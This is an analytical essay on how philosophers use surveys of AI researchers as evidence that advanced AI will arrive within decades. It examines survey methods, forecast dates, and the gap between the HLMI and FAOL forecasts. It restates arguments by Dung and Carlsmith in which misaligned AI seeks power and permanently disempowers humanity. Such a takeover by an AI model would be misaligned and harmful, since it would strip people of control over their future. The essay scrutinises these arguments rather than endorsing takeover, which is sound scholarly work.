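# Surveys of AI researchers as evidence that advanced AI will arrive within decades

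## The arrival premise and the surveys cited for it

Since 2009, several teams have surveyed people who publish on artificial intelligence, asking when they expect machines to outperform humans at every kind of work. Individual answers vary widely, and the teams usually summarize them as the year by which respondents, taken together, give a 50% chance of this happening. In the longest-running series, that year was 2061 among researchers who answered in 2016 and 2042 among those who answered in December 2024. Some philosophical arguments that AI will end human control over the future depend on the premise that people can build sufficiently powerful AI within decades, and authors cite the surveys as part of the evidence for it.

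### An argument with a deadline

The philosopher Leonard Dung published an unusually explicit argument of this kind in 2024. Its conclusion is that AI will have permanently disempowered humanity by 2100, and it has five premises:

1. By 2100, humanity is capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, someone will build it by 2100.
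3. If someone builds it, at least some of the AI with this capability will be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its designers wanted it to have.
4. If misaligned AI with this capability exists, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed.

Dung gives "disempowered" and "capable" special meanings. Humanity is disempowered when it permanently loses the ability to determine its own future. This could happen through extinction, or humans could survive with no say in the decisions that govern their lives, roughly as chimpanzees now live in relation to humans. An AI is capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed if it tried, which makes the fifth premise close to true by definition. Humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100 if the AI would exist by then, provided that states, companies and other key actors put in enough effort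 and did little enough to stop it. Predictions about what anyone will choose to do are therefore part of the second premise, not the first.

The first premise, called the arrival premise here, is that people can build AI able to disempower humanity within a stated period, such as by 2100. The later steps use the same deadline, so without it the argument would show only that humanity loses control at some point. An undated premise would also be very hard to deny, since someone who thinks today's methods are a dead end can still grant that engineers might build such AI in a thousand years. Dung treats the choice of year as a trade-off, because a later date makes the argument easier to believe, while an earlier one makes its conclusion more radical and more pressing. He chooses 2100 partly because children born now are likely to live to see it.

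Once the arrival premise has a date, it is a forecast, and readers can assign it a probability. Dung invites them to do this for all five premises. Because the argument is deductively valid, the probability that all five are true is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion. A reader who gives 80% to the first premise, and 80% to each later one assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a lower bound of about 33%. For a reader who gives the arrival premise only 30%, the lower bound can be no higher than 30%, however sure they are of the other premises.

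Dung bases that first number mainly on an argument from scale. Language models have improved on nearly every interesting task as developers made them larger and trained them on more data, and he cites researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate that the computing power available for training the largest models will grow by roughly ten orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2100. He calls the argument tentative. Its opponents hold that present methods lack some ingredient of intelligence that no amount of scale will supply. Philosophers and their readers are not well placed to settle that dispute.

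A survey of researchers seems to avoid this difficulty, because the respondents work on the technology and answer with a year and a probability, which is the form the premise requires. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest of these surveys and gives much the same rationale, that researchers know the technology and how it has developed, so they can make educated guesses about where it will go. It cautions that these researchers may lack skill at forecasting, or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect the pace, and it presents their answers as only one piece of a puzzle. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), also counts direct knowledge of technical progress as the strength of expert surveys, but it warns that optimists about AI may be over-represented among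 researchers and that the wording of a question can change the answer substantially.

### How a survey of AI researchers works

The most often cited series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times. Her team emails invitations to people who published in the previous year at leading venues for AI research, such as the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. About one in ten of those invited responded to the 2024 survey.

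Respondents then read a definition of what they are to forecast. In ESPAI, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines could do the same for every occupation. In both cases the team tells respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not it is adopted, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself the qualification. Respondents have put FAOL decades later than HLMI in every round, although the two definitions sound similar.

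Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimate the probability of arrival by each (the fixed-years format). The other half see the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and estimate how many years it will take for the probability of arrival to reach each one (the fixed-probabilities format).

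The team fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points, which gives each respondent a probability for every future year, including years the survey didn't mention. The mean of these curves is the aggregate forecast for the whole group. A forecast's 50% year is the year by which it gives a 50% chance of arrival. When a newspaper reports that AI researchers expect human-level AI by some date, the date is normally the 50% year of an aggregate forecast like this one.

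The 2047 that Grace and her co-authors report for 2023 is a point on an averaged curve, but it is easily mistaken for a median. A median of 2047 would mean that half the researchers put their own even chance at 2047 or earlier, which the averaged curve does not establish. Even specialists blur the distinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, for example, calls 2047 a "median estimate", which a reader could easily take for the view of the middle researcher.

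### The main surveys

Two surveys outside the ESPAI series often come up in the same discussions. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013, when the field was much smaller, and Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran another in 2019. Both used the term HLMI, or a close variant, for a somewhat less demanding standard than ESPAI's, which covers every task.

| Survey | Fielded | Population | Respondents | HLMI 50% year |
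| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Participants at two AI conferences, members of a Greek AI society, highly cited AI authors | 170 | 2040 (median answer) |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 296 | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 2059 (2060 in some accounts) |
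| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Authors at six venues (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR) | 2,778, of whom 1,714 on HLMI | 2047 |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,580 after exclusions | 2042 |

The 2042 date in the last row comes from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, which reported on *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in October 2026. AI Impacts lists the paper on its home page with a short summary that gives no dates for HLMI. Portfolio reports that the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts describes the 2024 survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, which cannot be right by number of respondents, since the same page lists 2,778 for the year before.

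The two figures for 2022 probably differ because of rounding. Grace and colleagues give the year as 2060, but elsewhere in the same paper they put the 2022 forecast at 37 years, which works out to 2059, the year in Portfolio. From 2022 to 2023, the 50% year moved earlier by thirteen years if the 2022 figure is 2060, or by twelve if it is 2059.

Within the ESPAI series, most of the movement is recent. The 50% year hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then became much earlier in the 2023 survey and another five years earlier in 2024. It was 45 years away when researchers were asked in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. Müller and Bostrom's median of 2040 is not directly comparable, because it comes from a small, mixed group who were considering a less demanding definition. The table therefore doesn't show that researchers grew more cautious between 2013 and 2016 and then changed their minds back.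 Zhang's survey drew on the same two conferences as the ESPAI rounds before and after it, and its 50% year fell between theirs, though it also used a different definition.

Citing these surveys by year of publication can mislead readers, because the papers appeared months or years after the researchers answered. The 2016 results appeared as a preprint, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018. AI Impacts first published a summary of the 2022 results on its own site, and they appeared in a journal only as a comparison in the paper on the 2023 survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released that paper as a preprint in January 2024, three months after the last answers came in, and the journal version is dated October 2025. An author who writes "a 2025 survey found 2047" is therefore quoting opinions from October 2023.

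The gap is even longer for the 2024 survey. At the end of October 2025, Grace still listed the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Portfolio dates publication to September 2026, about 21 months after the team had collected the answers.

### Why answers from late 2024 are already old

A delay of that length matters because researchers' collective forecast can move far in a short time. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the 50% year for HLMI came forward by more than a decade. By October 2026 the December 2024 answers are 22 months old, and in those months AI systems have begun to do a noticeable part of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects some of the evidence. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them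 roughly four times as productive. When the company compared model and human decisions about how to proceed in AI research, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose and design experiments. It reports that this ability, expressed as a multiplier on computing power, has doubled every three months since December 2025, and that the best model, Opus 5.5, now exceeds the human expert baseline.

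These results don't measure HLMI. The fourfold figure is Anthropic's assessment of itself, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says it is probably too high. The tasks in *TasteVal* have quick feedback and easily checked results, which much research lacks, and the best model's score is very uncertain (a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). A machine could do well on both measures and still be unable to wire a house. But a researcher asked for a date today would certainly take such results into account, and the people who answered in December 2024 could not. The same group would probably name earlier years now, though this is a guess until AI Impacts publishes a newer round.

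More recent polls are poor substitutes. Cybernews, a technology publication, questioned 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them said artificial general intelligence already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll defined it as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, which leaves out physical work and cost. Because the poll had so few respondents and used a much less demanding definition than the surveys in the table, it cannot be added as a seventh row.

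## Establishing what a philosopher's survey citation is meant to prove

Suppose a philosophy paper contains the sentence "Many AI researchers expect human-level AI within decades" and cites ESPAI. The author may want readers to conclude that such AI will probably arrive within decades. Or the author may only be answering a critic who thinks no serious researcher expects it, or explaining why the subject deserves a paper. A survey can be good enough for one of these purposes and far too weak for another, so anyone judging the citation has to work out which one the author has in mind.

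### Four uses of a survey

The most demanding use of a survey is as evidence of when advanced AI will arrive. The author reasons that because researchers give a 50% chance of advanced AI by some year, and are in a position to know, the true chance is near 50%. The arrival premise needs this kind of support. This use is also the easiest to get wrong, because a mistake about the definition of advanced AI, the averaging of answers, the sample or the respondents' forecasting skill can make the inference fail.

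Rebutting a critic takes much less evidence. If the critic claims that no expert expects advanced AI soon, the philosopher only has to point to some experts who do. The average forecast and the views of people who didn't respond to the survey matter little. A successful rebuttal shows that the critic has misdescribed the field, but not whether the experts who expect advanced AI soon are right.

Authors also cite surveys as a reason to take the question seriously. On this view, a modest probability is enough when the stakes are high, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. The survey then only has to show that people who know the technology do not treat the probability as negligible.

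The remaining use of a survey citation is to support a claim about danger. Several surveys cover how good or bad the results of advanced AI would be, as well as when it will come. The best-known results are ESPAI's medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. These figures bear on the later premises of an argument like Dung's, about what misaligned AI would do, and not on when anyone could build advanced AI.

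### Carlsmith's evidence for 2070

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, comes close to citing a survey as evidence for a date. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Its six premises are about what will happen by 2070. The first is that it will be possible and financially feasible by then to build what he calls APS systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.

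Carlsmith spends only a few paragraphs on how likely this is, and offers what he calls "a few quick data points". One is Ajeya Cotra's model, which extrapolates from trends in machine learning, using the human brain as a benchmark, and gives a probability of more than 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070. Another comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, where the median forecast for the first artificial general intelligence was 2038 as of April 2021. The last is the 2016 ESPAI survey, which he dates to 2017, the year of the preprint. He reports that its median probability by 2066 was above 30% or above 50% for HLMI, and 3% or 10% for FAOL, depending on the question.

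He then cautions that the experts' views are "notably inconsistent" and says he doesn't think the specific numbers should get much weight. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, for example, the forecasts reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 45 years, but of FAOL only in 122.

Carlsmith puts the probability of the premise at about 65%. He doesn't calculate this from the three data points, and he says his views come partly from longer investigations at Open Philanthropy, including Cotra's. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but anything under 10% strikes him as "weirdly confident". He estimates each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, so halving the first probability and keeping the rest also halves his overall estimate of existential catastrophe by 2070. That estimate was about 5% in 2021, and he raised it to more than 10% a year later.

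Someone who cites Carlsmith for the claim that surveys make such AI likely by 2070 therefore misreads him. He does mention a survey when discussing that premise, but he gives it almost no weight.

### Dung's case without surveys

Dung, whose argument has a similar structure, remarks in a note that Carlsmith's case for the first premise focuses on "second-order evidence like surveys". Second-order evidence is evidence about what informed people believe, as opposed to evidence about AI itself. The description fits Carlsmith's list as a whole, though it suggests he gives the survey more weight than he does. Dung wanted a different kind of support, and he cites no survey of AI researchers in his main text, notes or reference list. He mentions surveys only in that remark about Carlsmith.

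He begins his own case by arguing that AI could disempower humanity without being superintelligent, that is, vastly better than humans at virtually every kind of thinking. Superintelligence would surely be enough, but it could also be enough for AI to surpass humans in a few domains that confer power, such as hacking, engineering or military strategy. Such a system would process information faster than a brain, would never tire and could coordinate almost instantly with other systems. Its owners could run hundreds of thousands of copies on the computers they had used to train it.

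He then argues from scale that developers can get there, and can even build AI that surpasses humans in virtually every kind of thinking. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its accuracy at this improves smoothly, following a power law, as developers increase the model's size, the data or the computing power. Other abilities are harder to predict from scale, but larger models have gained some that smaller models lacked. Dung also argues that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped just short of the human level, because the gap between GPT-1 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models of 2018 and 2023, seems to him a lot larger than the gap between GPT-4 and human reasoning.

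The remaining question is whether developers will have enough computing power before 2100. Here he relies on Cotra's projection, which combines two trends. Computing gets cheaper as hardware and software improve, and developers can spend more on computing as the economy grows and AI becomes a larger part of it.

Dung concedes that predicting scientific and technological progress is very hard and often impossible, though he thinks this should also stop people from being extremely confident that such AI won't arrive. He also grants that a nuclear war or similar disaster could halt technological progress, and he asks readers to lower their confidence in the premise according to how likely they think that is. If scaling fails, he relies on the amount of time left. The field of AI is usually said to have begun in 1956, and when he was writing, more years remained before 2100 than had passed since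 the field began.

Arguing this way lets a reader see each step and attack it. For instance, comparing the gap between GPT-1 and GPT-4 with the gap between GPT-4 and a human requires a common scale, and Dung offers only an impression drawn from usefulness and test results. The projection of computing power shows how large models could become, but not whether size is enough. However, a reader can't work out from the argument whether to put the premise at 60% or at 95%. A survey provides a number, but without the reasons for it.

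An author could use both the surveys and the evidence from scaling, but should not count them as independent evidence, because many of the researchers who answered in 2023 and 2024 presumably had scaling in mind when they made their forecasts.

### Answering the claim that no expert expects it

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) appeals to expert opinion to rebut the claim that AI with general abilities is impossible. Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will gain a great deal of power, and asks in what sense humans would then lose theirs. He addresses the impossibility claim, which Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have defended at length, in a note. He first mentions William Rapaport's reply that their results show at most the limits of current techniques. He then adds that many experts take seriously the possibility of generally capable systems within decades, citing Max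 Roser's 2023 overview of expert opinion.

Bales cites expert opinion to show that Landgrebe and Smith are not speaking for a settled consensus. He gives no year or percentage, and he doesn't need them for this point. Expert opinion could not refute an argument that general AI is impossible, since the experts may have overlooked the obstacle. Bales concludes that nobody understands general intelligence well enough to be confident about whether or when machines will have it, so such systems "remain a live possibility". A later author who cited this note as evidence that general AI is likely by 2050 would be adding the date and the likelihood.

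A survey can also support a rebuttal even if it is too flawed to support a forecast. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of the 170 people who answered the 2012–13 survey were leading experts in AI, while the largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. That is a serious objection to treating the survey's median of 2040 as the field's considered view. But *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports separate results for the 29, all of them among the hundred most cited authors in AI, and their median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050. Those answers would have been enough to refute a critic who said in 2013 that no leading researcher expected human-level AI by mid-century.

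### A reason to look more closely

In *Superintelligence*, one of the books that philosophers cite most often on this subject, Bostrom (2014) is careful about dates. He points out in the first chapter that people have expected machines with human-level intelligence since the 1940s, usually in about twenty years, and that the expected date has moved a year later every year. He suggests that twenty years suits forecasters because it is close enough to attract attention and may be about as long as the rest of their careers. He also warns against the opposite mistake. Early researchers underestimated the difficulty, but that doesn't show how great it is, or how far researchers now are from overcoming it.

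The same chapter ends with the expert surveys. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, quotes the lesson Bostrom draws from them. Bostrom writes that it may be reasonable to believe that human-level machine intelligence has "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and a non-trivial chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later, and that the outcomes could range from extremely good to human extinction. He concludes that "the topic is worth a closer look".

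That conclusion could hold even if the surveys were badly wrong. Earlier in the chapter, Bostrom considers an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, and says that people should examine the prospect with the utmost seriousness even if they knew its probability to be only moderately small. If he is right about the stakes, his conclusion hardly depends on whether the chance of human-level AI by 2050 is 50% or 15%. That difference would matter a great deal to an author who used his book to support the premise that advanced AI will arrive within decades.

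Bostrom had helped to run one of the surveys, and the invitation told researchers that he would use the results in the book. Müller and Bostrom explain that some people worried about advanced AI while others ignored it or thought it science fiction, and that they wanted to find out how opinion was distributed. They stress that they aimed to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. They do think it fair to say that the results reveal a view among experts that AI will probably reach overall human ability by 2040 to 2050. An author who cites this result without the words "experts believe" turns a claim about what experts believed into a claim about the future.

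Their practical conclusion is that the answers are reason enough to research the effects of superintelligence before it is too late. They also offer a more modest version, which is that people should investigate the risks because there is no compelling reason they know of to think that progress in AI will stop or that superintelligent systems will be good for humanity. This version doesn't rely on the survey, so a reader who accepts it doesn't need the 170 answers as a reason to take the subject seriously, although they may help persuade someone who would otherwise dismiss it.

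Another team had reached a similar conclusion a few years earlier. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the team's survey at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, where most respondents expected human-level AI in the coming decades. The team concluded that the possibility of developing it relatively soon deserved serious consideration. Müller and Bostrom put the number of respondents at 21. That is too few to establish a date, and I would be cautious about even the modest conclusion, because people who attend a conference about building general AI are likely to think it can be built.

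### Surveys cited for danger

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has shown that a wide range of AI systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Despite his skepticism about the risk, his introduction cites ESPAI 2016, ESPAI 2022, Müller and Bostrom, and Zhang and colleagues to support the observation that many leading researchers "express sympathy for risk claims". He mentions no date for the arrival of advanced AI.

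Thorstad does not endorse the well-known years given in these four surveys, though a reader who follows his references may assume he does, because other authors cite the same surveys as evidence of when advanced AI will arrive. One way he lists to resist Carlsmith's argument is to doubt that anyone could build powerful enough AI by 2070. He refers there to Landgrebe and Smith and to his own work, and he does not use the surveys to defend the premise.

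The two subjects are easy to confuse because the same questionnaires cover both. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the 2016 ESPAI questionnaire had three sets of questions about when HLMI would arrive, three questions about an intelligence explosion, and one about what HLMI would mean for human welfare. The 2012–13 survey separated the subjects more clearly. It asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Someone who thought HLMI would never arrive could still answer, so the answers don't show when respondents expected it.

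The results show that groups can agree on when HLMI will arrive but disagree about how dangerous it will be. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2048 among participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among the most cited authors. On average, the conference participants gave existential catastrophe a probability of 18%, while the most cited authors gave it 8%.

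Müller and Bostrom summarize the answers about danger as a 31% probability that the development of advanced AI turns out "bad" or "extremely bad". That figure adds 13% for "on balance bad" to 18% for existential catastrophe. Both are means, whereas the survey's headline years are medians.

ESPAI's 5% and 10% medians imply only a little about whether advanced AI will arrive. A consistent respondent who gives a 10% chance to extinction caused by AI must give at least a 10% chance to the arrival of AI that can cause it. That minimum is far below what the argument for disempowerment needs, and it applies to no particular date unless the question specified one.

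A footnote in Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* uses a figure for the danger of AI for a suitably small purpose. The paper assumes that AI threatens humanity's existence and argues that safety measures may make matters worse. It compares AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk lets her climb higher, so she falls from a greater height. Safety measures may likewise postpone the first serious failure until AI is more powerful.

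Cappelen and colleagues attach the footnote to their opening remark that people regularly describe AI as an existential threat. The footnote reports that 36% of AI researchers in a survey agreed or weakly agreed that AI could cause a disaster on the level of full-scale nuclear war in the next century. Cappelen and colleagues take the figure from Stanford University's 2023 AI Index, an annual compilation of data about AI, and do not name the survey. It is probably the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, whose respondents worked on natural language processing, one branch of AI. An author who wants to reuse the number should check that survey for the original statement and the group surveyed.

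The figure being second-hand matters little for their purpose, since they assume the danger and only need to show that others believe in it. But the figure could not support the arrival premise. The 36% is the share of respondents who agreed that a disaster could happen, not a probability, and someone can agree with that while thinking a disaster very unlikely. A disaster of that size also would not require AI able to disempower humanity, because a much more limited system could start a war if a government gave it control of weapons. The same footnote cites books by Toby Ord and William MacAskill, but for their comparison of AI with nuclear and biological weapons, which also concerns danger rather than arrival.

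### Writing out the sentence

A reader can usually identify what a survey citation is meant to prove by writing out the claim it has to support, including a date, a capability and a probability. For the arrival premise, the claim would be something like "There is at least a 70% chance that by 2100 people will be able to build AI that could disempower humanity." The reader can then fill in the same three items from the passage that cites the survey, without adding anything the author left out.

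| Citing text | Date | Capability | Probability | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith | 2066 | HLMI | Over 30% or over 50%, depending on the question | Evidence for a date, with little weight |
| Bales | "Within decades" | Generally capable systems | None given | Rebuttal |
| Bostrom | Mid-century | Human-level machine intelligence | "Fairly sizeable" | Reason to take the question seriously |
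| Thorstad | None given | None given | None given | Researchers' concern about danger |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Next century | None given, only a disaster | None given (36% is a share of respondents) | Danger |

Only Carlsmith's row has a number everywhere the arrival premise needs one, and he is the author who warns against relying on it. The other authors' claims don't require the items missing from their rows. The gaps become a problem when someone cites one of these texts to support a dated forecast.

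The probability is what people most often get wrong. In *Will superintelligent machines destroy humanity*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant was alarmed to read that about 10% of AI researchers believed human-level AI would arrive within ten years. Another replied that this misread Müller and Bostrom, and that half of the researchers had given a 10% probability of HLMI by 2022. A third looked at the paper's graph of the proportion of experts at each level of confidence and thought the original claim might be right.

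Both versions could be true, since one counts researchers and the other reports a probability. But the first leaves out how confident a researcher had to be to count as believing it, so nobody can turn it into a probability for the arrival premise. In the survey, half of the respondents who named a year gave HLMI at least a 10% chance of existing by 2022, assuming no major disruption held science back.

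## Matching the survey question to the premise

The assumption about disruption is part of the survey question, so leaving it out misrepresents what the respondents predicted. Other parts of the wording matter even more, because surveys define HLMI differently and ESPAI's HLMI and FAOL questions seem to describe the same event.

### What the respondents read

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine intelligence able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of such a machine existing. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

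Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" because it provokes resistance, and "artificial general intelligence" because it would have tied the questionnaire to one group of researchers. They later thought they should have explained "most" in "most human professions". Many professions have few members, so machines could master most professions while most workers still had jobs that no machine could do. One expert also replied that they could not say what a "typical human" was.

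ESPAI sets a higher bar, under which HLMI exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The instructions on jury service and feasibility end with "Think feasibility, not adoption". A machine that could drive trucks better and more cheaply than people would therefore count, even if the law required human drivers. ESPAI makes the same assumption about science as Müller and Bostrom's survey. This wording appears in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the questionnaire for that round, and in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a summary of the next one.

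The FAOL question is about occupations. An occupation counts as automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when all occupations are automatable, meaning that for any of them "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply". The question does not include the assumption about science.

| Question | Work covered | Standard | Must machines be cheaper? | Science assumed undisrupted? |
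| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, HLMI | Most human professions | At least as good as a typical human | No | Yes |
| ESPAI, HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Yes | Yes |
| ESPAI, FAOL | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Yes | No |

Zhang's 2019 survey used yet another definition. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the paper on that survey, new respondents forecast when machines would be able to "collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks", and their 50% year was 2060. The paper calls this human-level machine intelligence and uses "HLMI" for both it and ESPAI's high-level version. The team also went back to people who had answered ESPAI in 2016, whose 50% year for the high-level version had moved from 2062 to 2076. Within the same survey, the more demanding high-level definition therefore got a date 16 years later.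 Different people answered the two questions, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap, but the difference between them is a good reason not to treat every "HLMI" date as a forecast of the same thing.

### Two dates for what looks like one event

Across the four ESPAI rounds, the gap between the year when forecasts reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the year when they reach a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) has ranged from 56 to 104 years. The figures for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

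| ESPAI round | HLMI 50% year | FAOL 50% year | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(The 122 years in the original paper on the 2016 survey would put FAOL at 2138, a small discrepancy that makes no difference here.)

These dates look incoherent given the definitions. If HLMI exists, machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists of tasks. A surgeon, for example, reads scans, cuts, stitches, explains the risks to the patient and decides what to do when something goes wrong. Machines could do each of these tasks, and they could also combine them into a working day, since that is itself a task. They could therefore do the surgeon's whole job. The same reasoning applies to every other occupation, so FAOL would have arrived as well.

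If that is right, FAOL can't come later than HLMI, so it must be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. FAOL could come first, since people do many tasks that are nobody's occupation, such as raising their own children. The wording of the FAOL question also supports this ordering. It refers to an occupation as "the task" and requires only that machines "could be built", whereas the HLMI question is about machines that exist. The 2022 questionnaire labels the FAOL questions "HLMI via jobs", so the ESPAI team seems to have meant the two as versions of one question.

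No respondent has to be inconsistent for this gap to appear, because different people answered the two questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 others answered the FAOL question. But the team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. The gap has also appeared in four rounds, so it is not due to chance in who got which question.

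The respondents also don't seem to expect a long delay between the two events. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 282 people to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that within thirty years of that point machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions, meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. The median answer was 60%. Such machines would make every occupation automatable, yet the 50% year for FAOL was 69 years after the one for HLMI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called this the weirdest part of the whole exercise. He asked whether researchers really expect people to have AI that is better than them at everything, including AI research, and leave it more or less unused for generations.

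*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the research organization RAND published in April 2026, shows how easily a reader can miss the puzzle. Its summary correctly describes ESPAI's HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task. But its methods chapter reports that researchers' dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about FAOL or about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition is Müller and Bostrom's, and the ESPAI respondents never saw it. The review explains that language models wrote most of its prose and that drafts that "conflated distinct concepts" had to be corrected, but this error remained.

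The mistake attaches the 2047 date to a much lower standard, so researchers appear more cautious than they were. It also makes the gap look reasonable, because anyone would expect machines to match typical humans in most professions long before they beat all workers in every occupation.

### Testing the explanations

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap, and according to Portfolio, the team still found the cause unclear after the 2024 survey. They do suggest several possible causes, and other answers in the survey help test some of them.

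One suggestion is that respondents expect a major disruption to science, such as a war. The HLMI question tells them to set this possibility aside and the FAOL question does not, so they could consistently give FAOL a later date. But this explains the whole gap only if they think such a disruption is very likely. In 2023 the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, or about 30% by 2037 if the chance rises evenly in between. It gave FAOL only a 10% chance by 2037. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and one treats the group as a single forecaster, the chance of science continuing undisrupted until 2037 can be no more than about 10% divided by 30%, or one in three.

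Researchers would then have to put the chance of a major disruption within 14 years at two in three. Their other answers don't fit that view. In the same survey, they gave most of 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The task questions, at least in the 2022 questionnaire, contain no assumption about science either. Fear of disruption may add some years to the FAOL date, but seventy is implausible.

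Another possibility is that respondents think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Robots might lag behind other machines, which would delay FAOL. Two survey results give reason to doubt this explanation. Before they dated FAOL, respondents named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted these answers into job families. The most common was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners, some of whom work with their hands, with 56. Construction and repair work were not in the top five. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that within 17 years machines could install the electrical wiring in a new home, seven years sooner than HLMI.

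The questions that come before FAOL are a more promising explanation. The 2022 questionnaire opens with the HLMI question. Respondents who get the FAOL question, however, must first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also name one of the last occupations to become automatable and give dates or probabilities for it. A respondent who has just estimated that mathematicians won't be automatable until 2110 can hardly say that all occupations will be automatable by 2050.

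If this is the cause, the FAOL answers may be the more careful ones. The word "every" in the HLMI definition means that the hardest task determines the date, but people who answer quickly may be thinking of typical tasks. A 2023 result suggests that they do. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, which was three years later than their date for HLMI. Machines could be better than every mathematician without solving such a problem, but the order is still odd for someone who had thought about the hardest tasks first. However, concentrating on one hard-to-automate occupation could also make people too pessimistic about the rest. An experiment that asked some respondents the FAOL question without the earlier ones would help to settle this.

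Some respondents may also have taken "automatable" to mean "automated", and so have forecast when machines will replace workers, even though the instructions tell them more than once to consider what is feasible. This reminder was already in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, directly after the request to name one of the last occupations to become automatable. Still, Grace and colleagues consider this misreading possible from their experience of testing the questions, and specialists make it too. The summary of the RAND review says that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but respondents were supposed to assume the opposite.

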